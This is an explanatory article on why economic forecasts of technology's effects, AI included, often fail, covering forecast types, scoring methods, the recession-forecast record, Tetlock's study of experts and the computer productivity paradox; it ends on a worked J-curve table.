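# Why expert forecasts of technology's economic effects often fail, and whether economic models are too fixed to anticipate disruption

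## What does it mean for an economic forecast to fail?

An economic forecast is a prediction about something economists measure, such as output, employment, prices or trade. Central banks rely on forecasts to set interest rates, governments to plan budgets, and students and careers advisers to judge which occupations will be hiring in ten years. New technologies make forecasting harder. People have asked economists how electricity, computers and now artificial intelligence (AI) would affect growth and jobs. The answers have often been wrong about when the effects would arrive, how large they would be, or what kind of effects to expect.

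When forecasts fail, people usually conclude both that experts forecast badly and that their models are too fixed to anticipate disruption. These are separate claims, because even a good model can produce a bad forecast if the forecaster enters the wrong oil price. A rigid model can also forecast well for decades, as long as nothing it holds fixed changes. Telling these cases apart requires establishing exactly what the forecaster stated and what counts as a miss.

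### Five kinds of statement

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay written as if in June 2028, after AI had displaced much of white-collar work. *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the essay US unemployment passes 10% and the stock market falls by 38%. The preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction". The headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) nonetheless said that the S&P 500 would drop 38% by June 2028. Share prices dipped that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay was partly responsible.

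The confusion is common because people call at least five different kinds of statement predictions, and each kind needs its own test. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | "Productivity will grow by 2.5% next year." | Growth lands far from 2.5% |
| Probability forecast | "There is a 20% chance of a recession next year." | Over many such forecasts, recessions come much more or less often than 20% of the time |
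| Conditional forecast | "If the tariff falls by half, imports will rise by 10%." | The tariff falls by half and imports do not respond that way |
| Scenario | "Suppose AI does most office work by 2028. Here is what could follow." | The steps contradict each other, or do not follow |
| Exposure estimate | "AI could do or assist 40% of an accountant's tasks." | AI cannot do those tasks, or careful raters cannot agree on the figure |

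Many official forecasts are conditional, though readers seldom treat them that way. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects how the economy would develop under existing law, to give Congress a neutral baseline for costing new bills, and says it does not intend the baseline as a prediction. Staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) forecast inflation on assumed paths for oil prices, exchange rates and interest rates. When such an assumption turns out false, a fair test compares actual inflation with what the forecasters would have published had they known the true path. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024) re-scored the ECB's record on that basis in *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000*. A conditional forecast can be hard to judge even when its condition holds. Suppose economists forecast that a tariff cut will raise imports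 by 10%. If the tariff is cut and imports rise by 10%, a consumer boom may have caused the increase, so judging the forecast also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the cut.

A forecast's label is a poor guide to which test applies to it. The ECB calls its conditional forecasts "projections", while IEEE's *Economic forecasting*, a reference page from the engineering association, uses that word only for the extension of a trend.

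Scenarios carry no probability, whereas projections may, according to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a textbook page, adds that each scenario in a set may be improbable, since the purpose is to explore a range. The Bank of England took up scenarios after Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed its forecasting in 2024, as Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* recounts. Because the Citrini essay is a scenario, a good 2028 would not refute it, and the relevant criticism concerns its logic. Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times, whom Lichtenberg cites, objected that if AI produces a great deal of output, then consumption or investment must rise to match it, and that firms have little reason to invest if nobody will be consuming later. In the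 essay, firms do put their profits into computing power, which answers the first half of the objection but not the second.

Exposure estimates are even easier to misread. The International Labour Organization's brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) describes these scores as measures of what AI could do with today's lists of job tasks. They don't account for whether firms would find it profitable to use AI for those tasks, or how demand for the work would change if it became cheaper. Counting lost jobs therefore cannot confirm or refute a score, but repeating the measurement can show that the score is unreliable. Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes a study in which researchers gave several AI models the same task descriptions and rubric. The models' estimates of the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%.

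### Five kinds of error

The most obvious way for a forecast to fail is to get the direction wrong, such as by predicting a rise when a fall follows. Forecasters more often misjudge the size of a change, and they can do so even when they predict its direction well. *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2022) reports that ECB staff's inflation projections were directionally accurate in statistical tests covering 1999 to 2022, even though the latest projections had fallen far short of actual inflation.

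Timing matters a great deal in forecasts about technology. An economist who predicts a productivity boom within five years has made a real mistake if it takes twenty, because a government or a pension fund may have acted on the date. This is a different mistake from predicting a boom that never comes. Forecasters who want to avoid failure usually leave out the date, because an undated prediction cannot fail.

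A forecaster can also predict the total effect on jobs correctly but misjudge which workers will be affected. Measures of how exposed different jobs are to new technology suggest how widely views on this can differ. In 2017 Frey and Osborne built a measure from the judgements of machine-learning experts, most of whom assumed that machines would remain unable to do creative, social and non-routine mental work. Its correlation with wages is −0.56, so it tends to rate low-paid jobs as more exposed. The ILO brief reports a correlation of +0.42 for a 2024 measure of exposure to language models by Eloundou and colleagues, which therefore tends to rate high-paid jobs as more exposed. Neither measure forecasts job losses, but a government that had used the first to target retraining money would have to redirect it to other people under the second.

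Forecasts can also omit effects entirely. These omissions are hard to score because the forecast contains no number to compare with the outcome. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) faced a mild version of this problem when it checked its 2012 employment projections for 2022. According to BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, the official list of occupations had changed in the meantime, and the agency compared only occupations that matched one to one in both years. The comparison therefore excluded jobs in redrawn or newly created categories.

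### Keeping score

Size errors are the easiest to quantify, but they mean little without something to compare them with. In a hypothetical country, labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew by 1.5% last year. A forecaster who believes in a new technology predicts faster growth each year. The naive benchmark, a simple rule that a forecast must beat to show skill, is that growth will be the same as the year before.

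| Year | Forecast (%) | Naive benchmark (%) | Outcome (%) | Forecast's error | Benchmark's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After two years, the forecast looks badly wrong. After four, its average error is 0.375 points, nearly a tie with the benchmark's 0.40. Many economists would square the errors before averaging them, because one large miss may do more harm than several small ones. On that measure the forecast does much better, scoring 0.21 against the benchmark's 0.38. Almost all of the benchmark's squared error comes from year 3, when growth jumped. A benchmark of "no change" is hard to beat in calm times but by construction can never predict a turning point, so the verdict depends on which years the judge includes and how much harm a large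 miss does.

A forecast can have large errors and still show skill if simple rules did worse. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) finds that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts missed badly in recent years but were still accurate relative to common benchmarks. By contrast, BLS expects its elaborate job projections to beat naive ones on most variables, but *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) found that they were mostly comparable at best.

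Probability forecasts need a different check, called calibration, which compares the stated probabilities with how often the events occur. Here is the record of another invented forecaster.

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that occurred | Share that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

This person is reliable when unsure but overconfident when sure. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. If recessions come in 15% of years, someone who forecasts a 15% chance every year will be well calibrated but won't help anyone tell which years are riskier. The Brier score penalizes both faults. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event occurs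 and 0.81 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

### What an economic model is

Behind many forecasts stands a model, a set of equations for how economic quantities depend on one another. Economists estimate the numbers in the equations from past data, then solve the system forward under assumptions about whatever lies outside it. One equation, for labour productivity growth in percent, is enough to show the parts:

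growth this year = 1.5 + 0.5 × (growth last year − 1.5) + shock

Growth is the variable, the quantity that changes. The 1.5 and the 0.5 are parameters, numbers that the economist sets or estimates once and then holds constant. The shock is a disturbance that moves the economy within the model without changing the model. If growth has been steady at 1.5% and a shock adds 1 percentage point, growth rises to 2.5%. With no more shocks, it then falls to 2.0%, 1.75% and 1.625% over the next three years, halving its distance from 1.5% each year. That 1.5% rate is called the steady state.

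Now suppose a new technology has permanently raised the normal rate to 2.5%. This is structural change, which means that the relationships a model describes have changed, not only the values of its variables. An economist who keeps the old equation sees growth of 2.5%, forecasts 2.0% for next year, is half a point too low, and makes the same error the year after. In the first year, the economist can't tell this case from the passing shock using the growth figures alone.

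The technologies most likely to cause such a change are general-purpose technologies, like electricity or computing, which most of the economy uses and engineers keep improving for decades. Economists look for their effects in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, and in total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. If output grows by 3% and hours worked by 1%, labour productivity grows by about 2%. Part of that growth may come from workers having more machines. If extra labour and capital together account for 1.6 percentage points of the 3% output growth, TFP growth accounts for the other 1.4. Because TFP growth is calculated as a remainder, it also includes any errors in measuring output, labour or capital.

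A forecaster can estimate the likely size of ordinary shocks from past ones, just as an insurer can estimate the risk of house fires by counting earlier fires. Uncertainty that nobody can express as one known set of probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. For example, nobody in 1900 had a record from which to estimate how often a technology like the computer appears.

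### Why famous wrong predictions prove little

Lists of experts' worst predictions about technology are nearly useless as evidence of how well experts forecast, because the compiler picked every entry for being wrong. If one group of experts got 50 of 1,000 forecasts badly wrong and another got 500 of 1,000 badly wrong, a compiler could still take 50 bad predictions from either group, and the two lists would look alike.

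Careful scoring does not fix this if the judge still selects cases by how they turned out. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a part that a forecaster could know beforehand and a larger part that was pure chance. One forecaster predicted exactly the knowable part, which is the best anyone could do. Another always added 2.5 to that prediction. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the second's was 2.51. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the second forecaster did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. Outcomes reach the top 5% partly by chance, which a forecaster cannot predict. The effect disappears when the knowable part is large, but few people would claim that it is large for the economic effects of a new technology.

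If the public checks forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate the danger, because false alarms go unnoticed and a correct warning is well rewarded, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains. Forecasters admired for such warnings deserve as much suspicion as experts ridiculed for their misses. Denrell and Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* argues, from a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts, that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. One forecaster in their data, Sung Won Sohn, was among the few to foresee a burst of high inflation, and credited a visit to a maker of $250 jeans who could not keep up with demand. In the two periods before, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds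 were just lucky*. His case is also an anecdote, so the argument has to rest on the statistical result.

The remedy is to choose the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking every answer to a survey in a given year or every forecast of growth above 3%. Lerch and colleagues show that grouping forecasts by what the forecaster stated avoids the bias created by grouping them by outcome. Single cases are useful only for showing that a certain kind of mistake is possible and how it came about.

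### A failed forecast and a failed model

Even a fair sample of failures doesn't show whether the models caused them. In a projection made only one quarter ahead, ECB staff underestimated inflation for the first quarter of 2022 by 2.0 percentage points, the largest such error since their projections began in 1998. In their 2022 article, Chahad and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of the recent errors to the assumptions fed into the models, above all energy prices, rather than to the models themselves. Staff had taken oil prices from futures markets, where traders had not anticipated the rise either.

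The figure should be treated with some caution because the ECB was examining its own forecasts. Its economists used the bank's own models to work out how much each wrong assumption had contributed, so the result partly assumes that the models were sound. Chahad and colleagues found in the 2024 article that, over the twelve years to early 2024, correcting the oil price alone cut the typical inflation error by only a little more than 15%, though correcting other assumptions helped further. Better inputs would also not have fixed at least one error in 2022. Wholesale electricity prices had historically taken three to twelve months to reach household bills, but this time they did so almost immediately in some countries. A model with the old delay built in would have underestimated inflation that winter even with a perfect forecast of energy prices.

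## How often do economists and other experts miss large changes?

Of the large changes economists try to forecast, recessions are the easiest to score them on, because recessions are common, economists forecast growth for dozens of countries every year, and statistics offices soon publish the outcome. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defined a recession as any year in which a country's output fell, and found 153 in 1,306 country-years (one country in one year), or 12%. In April of the year before each recession, the average private forecast was for falling output in 5 of the 153 cases.

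The private forecasts come from Consensus Economics, a firm that polls forecasters and publishes their average forecast. An and colleagues compared them with the forecasts published each April and October by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors and lends to its member countries. In the table, an error of −5.85 means growth was 5.85 percentage points below the forecast.

| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, private (of 153) | False alarms, private (of 1,153 other years) | Mean error in recessions, private | Recessions forecast, IMF | False alarms, IMF | Mean error in recessions, IMF |
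|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 8 | −5.85 | 6 | 14 | −5.85 |
| October, year before | 14 | 18 | −4.82 | 17 | 11 | −5.15 |
| April, same year | 84 | 27 | −2.01 | 81 | 24 | −1.94 |
| October, same year | 118 | 33 | −0.41 | 113 | 27 | −0.52 |

By the middle of the year before a recession, forecasters had usually begun to cut their growth forecasts below the average for other years. But they did not cut them nearly enough, and even in October of the recession year, the average private-sector forecast was still for growth in 35 cases.

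The table is somewhat unfair to forecasters because it selects years by how they turned out, a practice Lerch and colleagues warned against. If a country has a 12% chance of recession, growth is the most likely outcome, and an honest forecaster will usually predict growth. A fairer test groups the forecasts by what they predicted. In April of the year before, forecasters predicted 13 recessions, and 5 occurred. That 38% is about three times the usual rate of recession, so the predictions were informative, but forecasters rarely made them. A rule of never predicting a recession would have been right in 1,153 of the 1,306 cases, compared with 1,150 for the forecasters. By October of the year itself, the forecasters were right in 1,238 cases, much better than the rule but too late for most purposes.

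Forty of the 153 recessions fell in 2009, when the financial crisis hit most of these countries at once, so missing that one crisis counted as forty misses. But forecasters also missed the 70 recessions before 2008, predicting none of them by April of the year before each one.

### Why forecasters miss recessions

An and colleagues test some possible explanations but do not claim to know the reason. The simplest explanation is that forecasters lack the information. Data arrive late, and some recessions have causes that nobody could have seen in an economic model, such as the pandemic in 2020. The pattern barely changed when An and colleagues excluded recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, which suggests that unforeseeable financial crises are not the main problem.

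The models themselves are another possible cause. Many of them pull the economy back towards a steady state and rarely produce a large swing away from it, so forecasters who rely on them should miss booms as well as recessions, and they do. An and colleagues identified 175 booms, defined as years in which growth was more than one standard deviation (a measure of its usual spread) above the country's average. Even in December of a boom year, forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. This is consistent with a fault in the models but doesn't prove it, because overly cautious forecasters with excellent models would make the same errors.

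The habit of expecting a return to normal can also make forecasts more accurate. Loungani and Trehan (2002) report in *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* that forecasters in industrialised countries predict recoveries rather well. Forecasts made in April of the year before a recovery missed by 0.1 points on average, compared with 3.5 points for recessions. Most recessions in these countries had lasted less than a year, so assuming that growth would resume was usually right. That assumption failed in Britain, where the 1991 recession continued into 1992 but forecasters expected a normal year until mid-1992.

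Forecasters may also have poor incentives. Wrongly calling a recession may hurt a forecaster's reputation more than correctly calling one would help it, and clients may not want to hear bad news. Gary Shilling, a private forecaster whom Loungani and Trehan quote, said that "Most economists are paid to be cheerleaders." There is better evidence for herding, which means staying close to other people's forecasts. Loungani and Trehan cite work by Gallo, Granger and Jeon on three countries, including the United States, in which the previous month's average forecast strongly influenced each forecaster's next one. Forecasters who herd can converge on a number that is far from the truth.

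But IMF economists don't sell forecasts to clients, and their record is almost the same. Across all years, the correlation between their errors and those of private forecasters is above 0.9. The missed booms are also hard for the theory to explain, because a forecaster who only wanted to please clients would have every reason to predict a boom. Fear of standing out could explain both kinds of miss, and it could affect an official as much as a bank economist.

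### Testing for slow revision

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus argued that forecasters adjust to news slowly, and he described a way to test this. Suppose a forecaster expects 3% growth and then learns something that justifies only 1%. A forecaster who makes full use of the news cuts the forecast to 1% at once. The next revision depends on the next piece of news, which may be good or bad, so the first cut doesn't help predict it. A forecaster who adjusts slowly goes to 2%, then 1.5%, then 1.2%, so anyone who saw the first cut could have predicted more. Slow adjustment therefore makes successive revisions of the forecast for the same year correlated.

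An and colleagues estimated this equation:

summer revision = a + b × winter revision + country effect + error

The winter revision is the change in a forecast from October of the year before to April, and the summer revision is the change from April to October. The country effect lets the average revision differ between countries. Forecasters pass the test if b is zero and revise too slowly if it is positive. The estimate of b was 0.35 for private forecasts and 0.21 for the IMF's, and both are statistically significant. After private forecasters cut a forecast by 1 point over the winter, they cut it by another 0.35 points over the summer, on average. They were slower to revise for emerging economies (0.38) than for advanced ones (0.29).

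To see whether forecasters are also slow to revise in recessions, An and colleagues ran the test again with a separate slope for recession years. For the private forecasts, b was 0.35 in ordinary years and about 0.09 in recessions, which they could not distinguish from zero. On this evidence, slow revision occurs mostly in ordinary years and does not explain the missed recessions.

The test behind that conclusion could miss slow reactions in recession years. The second equation includes a separate term for those years, when forecasts fell by an extra 1.6 points over the summer, whatever forecasters had done in the winter. The test treats that whole drop as a response to fresh news. If some of that news was available by April, forecasters were slow after all, and the equation would not show it.

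Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, tested whether the IMF's forecast revisions predict its later errors, using data from 1990 to 2024 on 13 economic variables, each for up to 188 countries. They found that IMF economists overreact to news, especially good news, which leads them to raise forecasts too far. An and colleagues found slow revision instead, but they studied revisions made within months of the outcome, whereas Aktuğ and Rezghi included forecasts made years ahead, for which the overreaction was stronger. Both teams found that forecasters use information more efficiently in downturns. Aktuğ and Rezghi suggest that forecasters pay closer attention in bad times because mistakes then have worse consequences for them.

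### The record since 2014

Later evaluations have not overturned these findings. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that the economist Andrew Brigden had reviewed the IMF's forecasts since 1988 and found that it was forecasting fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year in which they occurred. An and colleagues' figure for the same point in the year is just over half. Brigden included countries as small as Nauru, which may account for some of the difference.

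In 2022, US forecasters made the opposite mistake. Interest rates were rising fast, and in October economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal put the chance of a recession within twelve months at 63% on average. No recession came, and output grew by almost 3% in 2023. A single outcome cannot show that a 63% forecast was badly calibrated, though its Brier score of about 0.40 is worse than the 0.25 for a coin-flip forecast. An and colleagues' method would probably not have counted this as a false alarm, because most forecasts of growth for 2023 as a whole stayed slightly above zero. Still, the episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters are unwilling to predict bad news. It is more consistent with herding, since so many of them predicted the same bad news at the same time.

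Forecasts several years ahead matter more for understanding technology's effects than forecasts for the next year. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found little bias in the IMF's short-term growth forecasts, but found that its forecasts two to five years ahead tended to overestimate growth. In up to half of countries, these longer-term forecasts were less accurate than a naive benchmark, the country's recent average growth.

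*Looking for Underlying Structure in WEO Forecasts* (Sholomytskyi, 2026) confirmed the optimism for 29 economies between 1999 and 2023 and looked for its causes. Growth in other countries tends to move with growth in the United States and China, but this link was weaker in IMF forecasts than in the historical data, and the gap did not narrow over those years. Sholomytskyi suggests checking the economists' judgement against structural models that include such links explicitly, which implies that too little modelling may have been the problem in this case.

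### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing people who comment or advise on politics and economics for a living, a broader group than growth forecasters, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 of them and had collected 82,361 forecasts by 2003, according to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007). *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) puts the number at about 28,000. The larger figure probably counts each probability separately, since the typical question called for three.

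In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes how Tetlock tested experts' forecasts. Tetlock might ask whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among the three. He then scored calibration and discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience.

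The experts in Tetlock's study barely beat a rule that gives each outcome a one-in-three chance, which Tetlock likened to a chimpanzee throwing darts. They did slightly worse than a rule that extended the recent past, and much worse than formal statistical models. Being a specialist in the subject of the question made little difference. The experts were also overconfident, since events to which they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time, as Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

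Style of thinking did affect accuracy. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who piece together many sources and hold their views loosely. Foxes scored better on both measures, and some of them beat the extrapolation rule, though not by much. One reason is that they changed their minds more when events surprised them, moving about 59% as far as probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. But foxes were less consistent when they had to consider many possibilities. Tetlock asked some experts to give a probability to each of many detailed scenarios in which Canada did or didn't break up. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and the foxes' average was 2.09.

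Collins notes that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors cancelled out, and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. But newspapers and television programmes rarely publish an average. They want a confident guest with a clear story, and according to Tetlock such people are generally worse forecasters.

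### What the chimpanzee comparison leaves out

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2005) to the usual summary of these results, that "experts are no better than chimps". Tetlock had left out questions that experts would find too easy, so the results are little evidence of how experts do on matters where their field agrees. Caplan added in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that the answer format helped the chimps. Tetlock had already divided the possible answers into sensible ranges, so nobody could guess, for example, that GDP would grow by a million per cent. In the one comparison with laypeople in Tetlock's book, a group of Berkeley psychology undergraduates did far worse than the experts and also worse than the chimps.

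Caplan is right about the popular summary, but Collins points out that neither chimps nor undergraduates are the right standard for judging experts. A government deciding whether to pay for expert forecasts could instead use a simple extrapolation for free, and that was more accurate than the experts. The experts were answering a survey, however, probably without much thought and with nothing at stake. Economists work harder on official forecasts, but the extra work did not help them much when they made forecasts in the spring before a recession.

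Tetlock also rejects the popular reading of the book. Michael Gove, a British politician who campaigned to leave the European Union, cited it as a reason to doubt experts' warnings about Brexit. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called this kind of use a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

### From recessions to technology

Tetlock's experts seem to have expected too much change, whereas the growth forecasters expected too little even a year ahead. An extrapolation rule can beat experts only if they often predict changes that don't happen, and Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. The growth forecasts may have shown too little change partly because Consensus Economics publishes an average, in which individual predictions of boom and slump cancel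 out.

The recession record is good evidence that forecasts stay too close to normal when something large is happening, but poor evidence of how often forecasts about technology fail. Recession forecasters learn within a year or so whether they were right and then try again, whereas a ten-year forecast about AI has only one outcome, and economic history offers only a few comparable technologies. Recessions also tend to end, so forecasters who assume a return to normal growth are soon right again, as they would not be after a structural change.

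Evidence on long-range forecasts is scarce. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes Tetlock's statement that the accuracy of experts in the original study "declined toward chance five years out". Later results were a little more encouraging. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from a few dozen people in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters predicted which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.034, against 0.057 for the others, and they clearly beat a forecast of no change at 10 and 25 years. On borders, specialists scored 0.097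 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance.

The samples were tiny, with only 15 nuclear specialists across both years, so the numbers deserve little weight. But the contrast is plausible. Building a nuclear bomb takes years of visible work that specialists can watch for, whereas a sudden war can move a border. The factories and power stations behind a new technology also take years to build and are hard to hide, but the uses people will find for it are much harder to foresee.

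## How well have experts predicted new technologies and their effect on productivity?

To forecast how a technology will affect productivity, an expert has to predict whether it will work and whether people will get more done by using it. Most of the forecasts that have been scored for accuracy cover only whether and when a technology would arrive.

### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

In 1967 Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a military strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000*. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Because the list is complete, a judge can score every entry instead of picking out the embarrassing ones.

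In 2002, Richard Albright had eight experts from science and industry grade technology forecasts from *The Year 2000*. Each expert rated every forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("what were they thinking?"), with 3 meaning "not yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reports that about 45% met this standard. The review relied on Albright's grades and asked how impressive they were.

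The highest-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Two of the four lowest-rated forecasts were about human hibernation, and the other two were excavation and power generation with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. Albright's article, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), reported that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, against less than half in every other field. Computing and communications had been getting cheaper and better for years, so Kahn and Wiener could extend an existing trend, but they had no such trend for hibernation.

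It is hard to tell whether 45% is a good score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same 100 items, and some of the forecasts were very vague, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". It is easier to show that Kahn and Wiener were too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations separately, with odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers from this that they thought each of the main 100 was more than 83% likely. Someone who gave all 100 a 90% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for giving each a 50% chance. Some of the misses were errors of timing, though, since the panel could rate a forecast as late.

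Luu, an engineer who writes about technology, graded a wider group from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. All of them did poorly. Several had made predictions too vague or too distant to score, and those given a percentage were Patrick Dixon (10%), Ray Kurzweil (7%) and Michio Kaku (3%). Kurzweil had claimed 86%. Luu got the 7% from the list of predictions that an admirer had cited to support that claim, so the score evidently depends a great deal on the grader. Kurzweil usually assumed that exponential growth would continue or speed up. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual rise would be more than a year. US life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years annually.

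The review has weaknesses that Luu partly acknowledges. One person graded all the predictions. Because everyone in the Wikipedia group failed, Luu added some better predictors from memory, so the conclusion that people with deep knowledge of a subject predict better than people with big ideas rests on cases chosen in hindsight. The percentages are also not comparable. For example, Bryan Caplan scored 100%, but mostly by betting against other people's wild predictions, which doesn't help identify what will be invented.

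*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post, gives an impression from reading many old predictions, without counting them. Its author thought that futurists had been fairly good at judging what would become feasible, but had often expected it too soon and had shown little ability to foresee which products would sell or how they would change society. Kahn and Wiener's success with business computers fits this pattern. They correctly predicted that computers would be everywhere, but the effects on productivity still surprised economists over the next few decades.

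### Computers and the productivity statistics

In 1987 the growth economist Robert Solow remarked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had been buying computers for decades, yet US labour productivity was growing slowly, at about 1.6% a year in the 1980s (the sum of the components in BLS's *Growth in labor productivity and its components*).

Then productivity growth picked up, to over 2.8% a year in the decade ending in 2005 (Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock, 2020). Few official forecasters expected this. In early 1997 the CBO forecast that the US economy would grow by little more than 2% a year over the following decade, but it grew by more than 4% in every year from 1997 to 2000. Private economists were also slow to recognize the change. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2007), Edge, Laubach and Williams found that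 economists' long-run forecasts in the 1990s behaved much like a simple statistical rule that revises its estimate gradually as new figures come in, and so lags behind any lasting change.

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, is the famous exception. In 1996 he argued that the official figures were missing a real gain in productivity, and he resisted colleagues who wanted higher interest rates. He turned out to be right, but this is a single case that people remember because his judgment proved correct.

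Forecasters had come to expect faster growth and were surprised when it ended. US productivity growth fell by half after 2005. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock calculate that GDP at the end of 2019 would have been about $4.2 trillion higher if the earlier pace had continued. The CBO eventually lowered its ten-year productivity forecast, according to *Unpacking the AI-Productivity Paradox* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Forecasters therefore missed both the speedup associated with computers and the slowdown that followed, both times because they expected recent growth to continue.

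### Why the gains come late

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David offered an explanation for Solow's puzzle by comparing computers with electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. When owners first switched to electricity, many replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel, but the factories worked much as before.

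The larger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant designing a new factory, and owners whose old factories still made money had little reason to hurry. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in the early 1880s. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity accelerated in the 1920s, about forty years after the power stations opened.

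In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a contradiction between astonishing new technologies and disappointing productivity figures. They expected measured productivity to dip before it rose, a pattern they later called the productivity J-curve. Reorganising a business is an investment, like building a factory, but statisticians count little of it as output. For example, they count purchased software but not the weeks that staff spend learning to work with it.

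Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours a week and produce one unit of goods per hour. The managers then move some of those hours into redesigning the work, which gradually makes the remaining hours more productive. The "full output" column counts each hour of redesign as the goods that hour would otherwise have produced.

| Year | Hours making goods | Hours redesigning | Goods per hour of production | Measured output | Full output | Measured growth | Full growth |
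|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100.0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 1.00 | 90.0 | 100 | −10.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 1.05 | 94.5 | 105 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 1.10 | 104.5 | 110 | 10.6% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 1.15 | 115.0 | 115 | 10.0% | 4.5% |

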